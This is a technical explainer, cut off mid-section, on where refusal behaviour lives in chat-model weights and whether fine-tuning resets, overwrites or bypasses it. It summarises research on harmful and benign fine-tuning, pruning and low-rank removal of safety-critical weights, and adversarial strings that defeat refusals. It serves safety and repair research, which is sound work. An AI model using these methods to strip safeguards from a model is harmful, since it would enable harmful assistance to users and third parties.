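# Safety-critical weights in chat models and whether fine-tuning returns them to their base-model values

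## How safety training and later fine-tuning change a chat model's weights

A chat model is a language model trained in two phases. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it on conversations so that it follows instructions and declines requests for harmful help. Both phases adjust the same numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, or who pays for a training service, can adjust them further. Practitioners call this fine-tuning, and researchers have known since 2023 that it often weakens or removes a model's refusals.

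What happens to the weights during fine-tuning is less settled. Fine-tuning might return the weights behind refusal to their values before safety training, move them to new values, or leave them alone and defeat refusal by changing other weights. This matters to developers who want to protect or repair a model, because the remedies differ.

### Weights, layers and activations

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of thousands of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to language models, gives the usual depth as 12 to more than 100 layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

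Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text: it updates the vector at one token using the vectors at that token and the ones before it. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains in its account of the architecture. Both blocks add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the step that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives is:

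h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The weights are the entries of the matrices inside these blocks, and they do not depend on the input. The model's activations are the intermediate results it computes from each input, including the vectors h, h′ and h″. Since every block only adds to the running vector, a later block can cancel what an earlier one added. Changing one layer can therefore remove a behaviour that arises in another.

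### From base model to aligned model

Pretraining, the first phase of training, produces the base model, with weights W0. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. Developers turn it into a chat model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, usually followed by training on preferences between answers. The result is the aligned model, with weights WA.

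Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during this second phase. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, describes one method. After a round of supervised training on safety data, the model produces three answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model labels them. If the three answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a pair, with the refusal marked as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The same training run also includes ordinary instructions and answers, because the safety data alone would pair short requests almost only with refusals.

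The alignment update, WA − W0, combines what the model learned about refusing with what it learned about following instructions, formatting replies and keeping to the role of assistant. Nothing in the weights marks which changes relate to refusing, and this complicates what follows.

### The finding that opened the question

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on small sets of examples. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After training on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, the share of answers with the top score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With a hundred examples, the shares were 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-example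 run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

Fine-tuning also weakened safety without openly harmful data. Training on ten conversations that named the model an "absolutely obedient agent", none with toxic content, raised the harmfulness rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on the ten conversations is harmful fine-tuning, and training on Alpaca is benign fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning did less damage, but well-meaning users do it routinely, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues suspect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most of them do not know it can lower safety.

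In these experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, down from 8.00 before. If all its weights had returned to their pretrained values, it would probably have lost most of that ability, so a full return to the base model is unlikely. The remaining question is whether the smaller set of weights on which refusal depends returned to its pretrained values.

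The ten-example run on Llama-2 took only five update steps, using the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00005. In so short a run, AdamW moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so the five steps could move any single weight by no more than roughly 0.00025. They could not have fully returned a weight to its base-model value if safety training had moved it further than that.

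Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the loss of safety after benign fine-tuning: the model forgets its earlier safety training, or the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Neither explanation covers where in the weights the loss occurs.

Benign fine-tuning also tends to reduce refusal in newer models. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, ran 16 benign fine-tunes on four newer open models and measured refusal on seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before, but the size of the drop varied widely. Training on Dolly, a set of general instruction data, lowered refusal by between 26 and 44 percentage points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but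 such a wide spread makes it doubtful that one mechanism operates at the same strength everywhere.

### Two updates, rank and LoRA

Write WF for the weights of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning update is then WF − WA, and the distance of the final model from its pretrained ancestor splits into two parts:

WF − W0 = (WA − W0) + (WF − WA)

If fine-tuning returns a set of weights completely to their base values, its update to those weights equals the alignment update with the sign reversed. The training procedure is not designed to produce this result. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Qi and colleagues express fine-tuning as a search for the change to the aligned weights that makes the example answers as probable as possible. The base weights, W0, do not appear in the formula. If fine-tuning does move the weights back towards W0, it is because doing so happens to be an efficient way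 to fit the new examples.

Many fine-tunes restrict the update further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. A matrix's rank is its number of independent rows, so in a matrix of rank 16 every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. LoRA stores the added matrix as the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

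A rank-16 update cannot cancel an alignment update of higher rank, so it cannot return the whole matrix to its base-model values, though it could still do so along a few directions or bring a few entries close to those values. Fine-tuning also leaves unchanged any matrix it does not adapt. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) includes runs that adapt only two of the attention matrices in each layer. The MLP weights in those runs stay exactly at their aligned values, so if refusal falls, changes to those weights cannot be the reason.

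Computing the two updates requires all three sets of weights, so it can't be done for closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, where outsiders can observe only behaviour. Suitable open weights are plentiful. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, lists 21 public checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and an aligned version for each of seven model families. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) releases the weights from every major training stage. Picking the right base model still takes care. InternLM2, for instance, has two public pretrained releases, one of which went through additional pretraining and is not the parent of the chat model. Subtracting that release from the chat model would mix the effects of pretraining into the "alignment update".

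The word "base" can be misleading in this literature. Both Seth and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues often use it for the aligned chat model from which their fine-tuning starts. A sentence about falling below "the base model" therefore frequently refers to WA, not W0.

### How researchers score lost refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines as the fraction of harmful test requests whose answers a judge labels unsafe. It should be close to zero for an aligned model. The definition doesn't specify the judge, and two common choices measure different things.

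One method checks whether the model refused, in its simplest form by searching the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting any answer without them as a success for the attacker. The other judges whether the content is harmful, normally by having a language model read the request and the answer together. After one pass of Alpaca training on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 44.6% with the phrase search and 31.8% with GPT-4 as the judge. They also published examples where the two methods disagreed. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote a harmless one that found no link, but the phrase search counted it as a success because it contained no refusal phrase. When asked how to smuggle illegal substances past airport security, the model gave instructions, but the phrase search counted the answer as a refusal because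 the word "illegal" was on its list. Four of the researchers also graded 400 answers as harmful or harmless, and GPT-4 agreed with them well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Measures of compliance and harmful content still disagree when trained classifiers do the scoring. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored Alpaca-tuned models with one classifier for each and found compliance generally higher, since a model can answer a harmful question safely. On Llama-3.2-1B, their smallest model, the two measures moved in opposite directions during training. The harm classifier also misread some replies. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the classifier marked many of those letters unsafe. A model in that state has lost the ability to reply properly, which is different from losing refusal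 and is not evidence that the model has returned to an earlier state.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusal can depend heavily on the set-up, as results from training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakens refusal, though less than harmful fine-tuning does. Seth and colleagues measured a loss of at most 5.6 points from the same kind of data. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the Qwen3-4B checkpoint with the best maths score gave harmful answers to 8.5% of requests, down from 27.0% before any fine-tuning. Because the results vary this much, it is worth checking that a given fine-tune removed refusal before trying to explain how.

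### Reset, overwrite and bypass

Some of a chat model's weights may be safety-critical, meaning that removing them destroys refusal but leaves general ability mostly intact. Pruning experiments suggest that these weights make up around 3% of the total. If such weights exist, fine-tuning can defeat refusal in three ways.

In a **reset**, fine-tuning moves the safety-critical weights back towards their base-model values, W0. The damaged model lacks the alignment update on those weights, so adding it back should restore refusal. Holding the weights fixed during fine-tuning should prevent the loss of refusal. A developer could also watch for a reset by measuring whether the weights are drifting towards W0.

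In an **overwrite**, fine-tuning changes the same weights, but in a direction other than towards their base-model values, W0. Holding the weights fixed would again help, as would copying the aligned values back afterwards. Adding the alignment update is not equivalent to copying the values back, because the model never lost that update. It would apply the update a second time on top of the fine-tuning change, with effects that are hard to predict. A monitor that checks only for movement towards W0 would miss an overwrite.

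In a **bypass**, the safety-critical weights stay close to the values safety training gave them, and refusal fails because other weights have changed. Freezing the safety-critical weights doesn't prevent this, and restoring their aligned values doesn't fix it, because they have barely changed. Repairing the model requires finding the changes in other weights or shrinking the whole fine-tuning update, which also contains what the user wanted the model to learn.

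Mixtures of reset and bypass are possible, and perhaps likely. Fine-tuning could partly reset one layer and bypass another, or its effect could differ between harmful and benign data. If the safety-critical weights are frozen and the training examples reward compliance, training that would otherwise have reset those weights may produce a bypass instead.

### Behaviour, activations and weights

People often say a model that has lost its refusals has gone back to its base model. This can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the model behaves like the base model, its activations resemble the base model's, or its weights have returned to their base-model values, W0.

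In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, a reader describes a return towards base-model behaviour as the default result to expect when something breaks fine-tuning. This is plausible as a claim about behaviour, but the comment does not address the weights. A change in behaviour also does not always come with a matching change in activations. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusal in language models that take audio input while leaving their internal detection of harm intact. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that training in languages other than English often shifted internal representations less than training in English did, but these smaller shifts could still cause exaggerated compliance or refusal.

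An aligned model's activations already resemble the base model's before any later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model's resemblance to the base model also has to be compared with the aligned model's. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler recurring patterns called features. They found that some of the features that mediate refusal in chat models already exist in the base model, but respond to harmful instructions only in the chat version. If a fine-tuned model shares many features with its base model, the aligned model may have those features too.

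For example, a toy model with three weights, p, q and r, computes the activation (p + q)x from an input x, then multiplies it by r to get the output. With q at 1, safety training lowers p from 1 to 0, which halves the output. If p and q are the safety-critical weights, fine-tuning can bring the output back up by changing either of them, or by changing r, which is not safety-critical.

| Model | p | q | r | Activation at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 |
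|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Aligned | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned, reset | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned, overwrite | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned, bypass | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

All three fine-tuned versions give exactly the base model's output for every possible x, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart. The activation distinguishes the bypass, which leaves it at its aligned value, but in both the overwrite and the reset it matches the base model's. Only comparing the weights can distinguish the overwrite from the reset. Measures such as the reset coefficient are meant for this comparison. The reset coefficient is the fraction of the alignment update that fine-tuning has undone on a chosen set of weights.

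A successful repair is also ambiguous about how fine-tuning changed the model. The alignment update here subtracts 1 from p. Repeating that subtraction in the reset model lowers the output to the aligned value of 3, but it also gives 3 in the overwritten model, where p was never returned to its base value. The same ambiguity applies to repairs of real models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method that takes the direction associated with refusal in the aligned model's activations and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights. Strengthening the refusal signal in this way could work after a reset, an overwrite or a bypass, so its success would not show which had occurred.

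## Pruning and low-rank removal: how small the safety-critical part is

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 3% of a chat model's weights are safety-critical. Pruning normally shrinks a network by setting its least useful weights to zero, but Wei and colleagues used pruning methods to look for the weights that refusal depends on. The paper calls these weights "neurons", though each is a single entry of a weight matrix. Other papers use "neuron" for a whole row or column, which can hold thousands of entries.

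### Scoring single weights

The method needs two sets of examples. The safety set pairs harmful requests from the public AdvBench list with Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals. The utility set pairs ordinary instructions with answers, from a copy of Alpaca without its safety-related examples. Wei and colleagues used samples of 128 pairs to score every weight in the attention and MLP matrices.

Their main score, SNIP, estimates how much the model's loss would change if one weight became zero. The loss L on an example is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. For a weight w, the score is

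SNIP(w) = average over examples of |w × ∂L/∂w|

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. Setting w to zero changes the weight by −w, so multiplying the derivative by −w gives a linear estimate of the resulting change in loss. Taking absolute values before averaging stops opposite effects in different examples from cancelling. The recorded refusals depend on the weights with high SNIP scores on the safety set.

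The second score, Wanda, needs no derivatives. Each entry of a matrix multiplies one component of the layer's input, and the score is

Wanda(w) = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the size of that input component over all the tokens in the answers (the square root of the sum of its squares). This is exactly how far the layer's own output would move if w alone became zero. It ignores what later layers do with the change, which SNIP takes into account through the derivative.

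Removing the weights with the highest safety scores damages general ability as well as refusal. Wei and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7b-Chat, and with either score the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so random guessing would score around 0.375, and the pruned model had lost essentially all the ability the tests measure. It had stopped refusing only in the sense that its output lacked the refusal phrases the safety test searched for, and that test would count nonsense as a successful attack. A model has to understand a request for five steps to commit fraud in order to turn it down, and many of the weights it needs for that are also used to answer ordinary questions.

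### Separating safety from general ability

Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight twice, once on each set of examples, and took a set difference. Within each row of a matrix, Sˢ(q) is the top q% of weights by safety score and Sᵘ(p) is the top p% by utility score. The weights to remove are those on the safety list but not on the utility list:

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

The table below applies this to an invented row of five weights, with p and q both set to 40 so that each list holds two weights. "Sensitivity" is the average size of ∂L/∂w, and each score is the sensitivity multiplied by the size of the weight.

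| Weight | Value | Sensitivity on refusals | Safety score | Sensitivity on ordinary answers | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| d | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| e | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The safety list contains weights a and b, and the utility list contains a and c, so the method removes only b. It keeps a because ordinary answers also need it, even though refusals depend on a more than on b. The method therefore finds only some of the weights that matter for refusal, those that matter for little else.

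The share of weights removed is smaller than q because weights that are also in the top p% for utility are kept. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, setting p and q both to 5 removed 2.41% of the weights. So roughly half of the top 5% for safety were also in the top 5% for utility, about ten times the overlap expected by chance.

### Removing directions instead of weights

A second version of the method, which Wei and colleagues call ActSVD, works on ranks. It collects the inputs X that a matrix W receives while the model answers, computes the outputs WX, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which those outputs are largest. If the columns of U are the top r directions, the matrix Π = UUᵀ keeps the part of any vector that lies along them and discards the rest. ΠW is then the rank-r matrix that best reproduces the original outputs on those inputs.

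Running this on refusals gives a projection Πₛ, and running it on ordinary answers gives Πᵤ. The part of the matrix to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW

where I is the identity matrix. Reading from the right, Πₛ keeps what W contributes along the main refusal directions, and I − Πᵤ then strips out anything that lies along the main directions for ordinary answers. Suppose a layer's output has three axes, with refusals mostly on the first and second and ordinary answers mostly on the first and third. Πₛ keeps axes one and two, I − Πᵤ deletes one and three, and only the second axis remains. Subtracting ΔW from W removes that axis from the layer's output and leaves the others alone.

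### What removal did to Llama-2

Wei and colleagues ran both versions on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-2-13b-Chat and tested the resulting models on 100 AdvBench requests kept out of the scoring. They measured attack success in ordinary use, with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in place, and under two attacks without it. One attack appended a string of text optimised to defeat refusals. The other sampled five answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. The table shows a selection of their results. It omits the sampling attack, which had success rates between 0.88 and 0.95 in these rows.

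| Model | Removed | Attack success, ordinary use | Attack success, added string | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 7b | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 13b | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 7b | at most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 13b | at most 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 13b | at most 120 of 5,120 ranks (other settings) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

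The usual summary is that removing under 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, pushes attack success close to 1 while accuracy stays above 0.5. This is accurate for the weights but incomplete.

The size of the safety-critical part depends on what counts as losing refusal. Removing 0.86% of the 7b model's weights did not measurably reduce accuracy and left the model vulnerable to both attacks, but it still refused 94% of plain requests. Plain refusal fell only when the share removed rose above 2%, and accuracy then fell too, from 0.58 to 0.51. Since guessing would score about 0.375, that drop is a third of the model's margin over chance. It is fair to call the 7b model "mostly intact" after rank removal, but generous after weight removal.

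The figures for ranks and weights also aren't directly comparable, because removing even one rank from a matrix normally changes every entry in it. In the 7b model, Wei and colleagues needed to remove far fewer than 2.5% of the ranks, since a change of rank six or less in each matrix worked about as well as one of rank 96.

Even where a rank-16 LoRA update is too small to cancel the alignment update, it can still make the rank-six change that broke most of the 7b model's plain refusals. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to return a matrix to its base values to break these refusals. A removal experiment can't show whether training on ordinary or harmful examples finds a change like this one.

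Two comparisons suggest that the safety scores identify weights that matter for safety. Removing a random 10% of the weights pushed the 7b model's accuracy below 0.5 and weakened its safety, while removing the weights with the lowest safety scores left accuracy largely stable and made the model slightly harder to attack. Wei and colleagues also tried a common alternative, training a simple classifier on the output of each attention head (a subunit of the attention block) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for over half of the 1,024 heads. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged refusal less than removing the weights from the set difference, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Many parts of the model therefore contain information about harm, but refusal does not especially depend on them.

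The weights most important for safety and those most important for utility overlap less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, which makes the two easier to separate in the MLPs. Wei and colleagues measured this by listing the top 5% of weights for each purpose in each matrix, then dividing the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. Comparing the top 100 directions gave the same pattern. Fine-tuning only the attention matrices, a common LoRA setting, may therefore be more likely to disturb refusal by accident, though Wei and colleagues did not test that.

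### Sorting whole neurons into four groups

Li and Kim (2024) reached a similarly small figure with larger units. Their *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* holds that when a model can already carry out a harmful request, safety training mainly teaches it to choose whether to fulfill or refuse the request. They treat this choice as a simple two-way classification and reason that a few components should be enough to perform it.

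Their units are neurons in the usual sense. Inside each attention or MLP block, one set of matrices produces a list of intermediate values, and another matrix turns that list into the block's output. Removing a unit deletes one of these values and all the weights leading into and out of it. In an MLP block of Llama-2-7b-Chat, that is more than 12,000 weights. A unit's score is the variance of its value over a set of examples, multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights. A unit that takes the same value on every example scores zero, however large that value is, so this score measures something different from what SNIP and Wanda measure.

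Li and Kim gave each unit a safety score and a utility score, then sorted the units into four groups. Redundant units have the lowest combined scores. Safety-critical units have the highest safety score relative to utility, and utility-critical units have the reverse. The remaining "complex" units serve both. To set the boundaries, they removed progressively smaller sets of units and chose the size that best damaged the targeted ability while sparing the other.

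| Model | Group removed | Share of units | Average accuracy | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | none | – | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | – | 61.2% | 2% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6% | 80% | 93% |
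| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | utility-critical | 6.8% | 44.4% | 16% | 24% |

In Llama-3, the safety-critical and utility-critical units have largely separate effects. Removing the safety-critical units ended most refusals, while removing nearly five times as many utility-critical units severely reduced accuracy but barely changed refusal. The separation is less clear in Llama-2. With its system prompt, the model still refused about four in five requests after losing its safety-critical units, and removing the utility-critical units reduced refusal slightly more.

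Subtracting the other three groups leaves about 71% of the units in Llama-2 and 85% in Llama-3 as complex units. The 1.3% figure therefore covers only the units that serve refusal alone, while refusal uses most of the model. If "safety-critical" means only that 1.3%, fine-tuning that damages refusal by changing complex units would count as bypassing the safety-critical weights, even though it changes weights on which refusal depends.

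### Scoring by a judge and testing with noise

A newer method changes both the score and the test. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, criticise SNIP for assuming that a weight is likely to vary in proportion to its own size. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

ESI(w) = |σ(w) × ∂S/∂w|

S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the answers to harmful prompts are safe. It replaces the probability of a recorded refusal, so it depends on what the model writes. The standard deviation σ(w) is a proxy for how far the weight w is likely to move. A single weight in one saved model has no standard deviation, so σ has to be calculated over a group of weights, such as the matrix that contains w.

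S is hard to differentiate because a model generates text by choosing one token at a time, and that choice has no derivative. Qi, Wu and colleagues replace each chosen token with a smooth mixture of all possible tokens, weighted heavily towards the most likely ones. They pass this mixture to the judge through a table that matches the two models' vocabularies. They can then compute the derivative of the judge's output with respect to each weight.

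They tested the ESI ranking by adding random noise to the top-scoring weights instead of zeroing them. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise on the top 1% raised attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.3% to 59.1%. Attack success was 37.6% with noise on the top 1% by SNIP, 36.8% with the top 1% by Wanda, and 15.6% with a random 1%. Noise on the top weights by ESI also raised attack success the most in the other models they tried, which ranged up to 235 billion parameters.

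This comparison is a little unfair to the older scores. SNIP predicts the effect of setting a weight to zero, but the test doesn't set weights to zero. Qi, Wu and colleagues also ranked weights by SNIP's safety score alone, without the set difference that Wei and colleagues had found essential. They also report no accuracy figures for their noise tests. The damaged models must often have written usable text, because the judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully carried out the request. However, the tests don't show that the weights serve only safety.

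ESI does not establish a fixed size for the safety-critical part, and the 1% of weights it mostly uses is a chosen budget. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to 0.1% of the weights raised attack success to 42.4%, and going from 1% to 5% added only three percentage points. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, attack success kept rising, from 3.2% to 17.6% with noise on 0.1% of the weights, 24.2% at 1% and 36.2% at 5%.

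### How far the estimates agree

With all three methods, damaging between 0.1% and 3% of a model can greatly weaken refusal, across several model families and sizes. The results differ more on how much of the model is safety-critical and where that part is, partly because the definitions differ. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, look for neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests. According to Li and Kim, that paper finds that under 1% of neurons are safety-critical, counting the fewest neurons whose removal noticeably weakens safety. Li and Kim count the most neurons they can remove before other abilities suffer. The two procedures would give different percentages even for the same model with the same scores.

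The locations differ as well. Zhao and colleagues find their neurons mainly in the attention blocks of early layers. In ordinary models, Qi, Wu and colleagues find many of the critical weights in the middle layers, both in the MLPs and in the attention blocks' value matrices, which determine what information attention passes along. In mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several alternative MLPs and send each token to only a few of them, the critical weights are mostly in the MLPs of late layers. If these locations are right, a study that measures weight changes only where the critical weights are in one kind of model may miss them in the other.

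A more serious objection is that the same method selects different weights when it is given different data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran existing methods on ten sets of harmful prompts each. They measured the overlap between the ten resulting sets of weights by dividing the number of weights found in all ten by the number found in at least one, so identical sets would score 1. Across four models, SNIP scored between 0.28 and 0.46, which fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after they removed the utility weights, as Wei and colleagues do. The same step lowered the scores for Wanda from 0.55–0.72 to 0.25–0.37, and for Zhao and colleagues' neurons from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. Under SNIP and Wanda, prompts about similar kinds of harm tended to give more similar sets of weights. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods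 do not find a stable safety region, and that one may not exist.

These overlaps are low if the goal is to find one fixed set of safety weights, but they are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have practically nothing in common. SNIP scored 0.18 on Llama-2-7b-Chat at one typical setting after removing utility weights, which means that at least 18% of each set appears in all ten. The sets therefore share a small core. Li, Su and colleagues did not remove that core by itself to see whether the model still refused, and they leave the link between overlap and safety to later work. They also describe their findings as a diagnosis of consistency that does not negate the methods' demonstrated effects.

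Wei and colleagues scored weights once on full refusals and once on only the opening words that signal a refusal, and removing the selected weights produced nearly the same trade-off between attack success and accuracy both times. Different selections can have the same effect if refusal depends on many weights and fails when enough of them are removed. The experiments found several small sets whose removal breaks refusal, but calling any one of them *the* safety-critical part would require the selections to converge on the same weights, and they don't. Studies that track how fine-tuning changes one such set should therefore repeat the measurement on sets chosen with other data and other scores, since the result could depend on the selection.

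The evidence also covers only one kind of safety, since nearly all the tests above check whether a model refuses an openly harmful request. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that studies of this kind support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but warns against inferring that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the model.

### Zero is not the base value

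Pruning has a more basic limit as evidence about resets, because it sets a weight to zero and the weight's base-model value is hardly ever zero. Pruning shows what refusal depends on now, which includes a great deal that the model learned in pretraining.

In the earlier example, the set difference selected only weight b. Suppose its base value was 0.49 and safety training raised it to 0.5. Removing b changes it by 0.5, but a full reset would change it by only 0.01, so the same straight-line estimate of the effect on refusals falls from 0.8 to 0.016. Weight e has a value of 0.1 and ranks fourth of five for safety. If its base value was 0.9, a reset would change it by 0.8, and with a sensitivity of 2.0 the effect would be 1.6, the largest in the example. Pruning would select b, but a search for weights whose reset would damage refusal should select e instead.

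Such a search would only need a small change to SNIP, replacing the weight's value with the distance that safety training moved it:

reset score(w) = average over examples of |(w_A − w_0) × ∂L/∂w|

Here w_A is the weight's aligned value and w_0 is its base value. The estimate should be more reliable than SNIP wherever safety training changed a weight by less than its magnitude, because linear estimates are less accurate for larger changes. Unlike SNIP, it requires the base model.

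A pruning score can also miss a safety-critical weight completely. In the toy model with weights p, q and r, safety training lowered p from 1 to 0. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the weight's current value, so they give p a score of zero, and pruning p changes nothing because it is already zero. Yet returning p to its base value of 1 undoes the whole effect of safety training. Rank removal has the same problem because it removes parts of the aligned matrix rather than parts of the alignment update.

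Two results suggest that this problem affects real models. Qi, Wu and colleagues applied ESI to the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which has had no explicit safety training but already failed to comply fully with many harmful requests. Adding noise to the top 0.1% of its weights raised attack success on HarmBench from 55.1% to 73.5%, so some weights matter for safe answers before there is any alignment update to undo. Li and Kim compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version and found that many of the chat model's safety-critical and complex units came from units that already served general ability, while the redundant units mostly stayed unused. Zeroing one of the repurposed units removes its earlier function along with whatever safety training added.

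Li and Kim's tracking of units through fine-tuning has a related gap, because it does not show which way the weights moved. After they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly, more than half of its safety-critical units had become complex units. This means the units' scores changed, which either a reset or an overwrite of their weights could cause. A unit could even change group while its own weights stayed fixed, because its score depends on the values it receives from earlier layers.

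The reset coefficient is also hard to interpret on weights chosen by pruning. If safety training barely moved those weights, fine-tuning has almost nothing to undo. A coefficient near 1 could then reflect a change too small to affect any answer, and a coefficient near 0 would not rule out a reset in weights that pruning didn't select. A direct test would set the chosen weights to their base-model values, instead of zero, and check whether the model still refuses.

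## Middle layers, and what happens when base and aligned weights are swapped

Swapping weights between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart comes close to that test. Swaps usually involve whole matrices or groups of layers, which are much larger units than those removed in pruning, so the experimenter needs some idea of which layers to swap. The best-known candidates are a band of middle layers, which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) call "safety layers" in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*.

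### A gap that opens partway through the network

A chat model receives each request inside a fixed template, so the last token before the answer is the same for every prompt. Its vector is identical across prompts when it enters the first layer, and differs only once the attention blocks bring in information from the request. Comparing this vector for two prompts after each layer shows the depth at which the model starts to process them differently.

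Li, Yao and colleagues made the comparison with cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers computed it at every layer for pairs of ordinary prompts and for pairs with one ordinary and one harmful prompt. The ordinary pairs serve as a baseline, because any two prompts on different subjects differ somewhat. The difference between the two averages can also be expressed as an angle. If ordinary pairs averaged 0.9 at some layer and mixed pairs 0.8, the angles would be about 26 and 37 degrees, a gap of 11 degrees.

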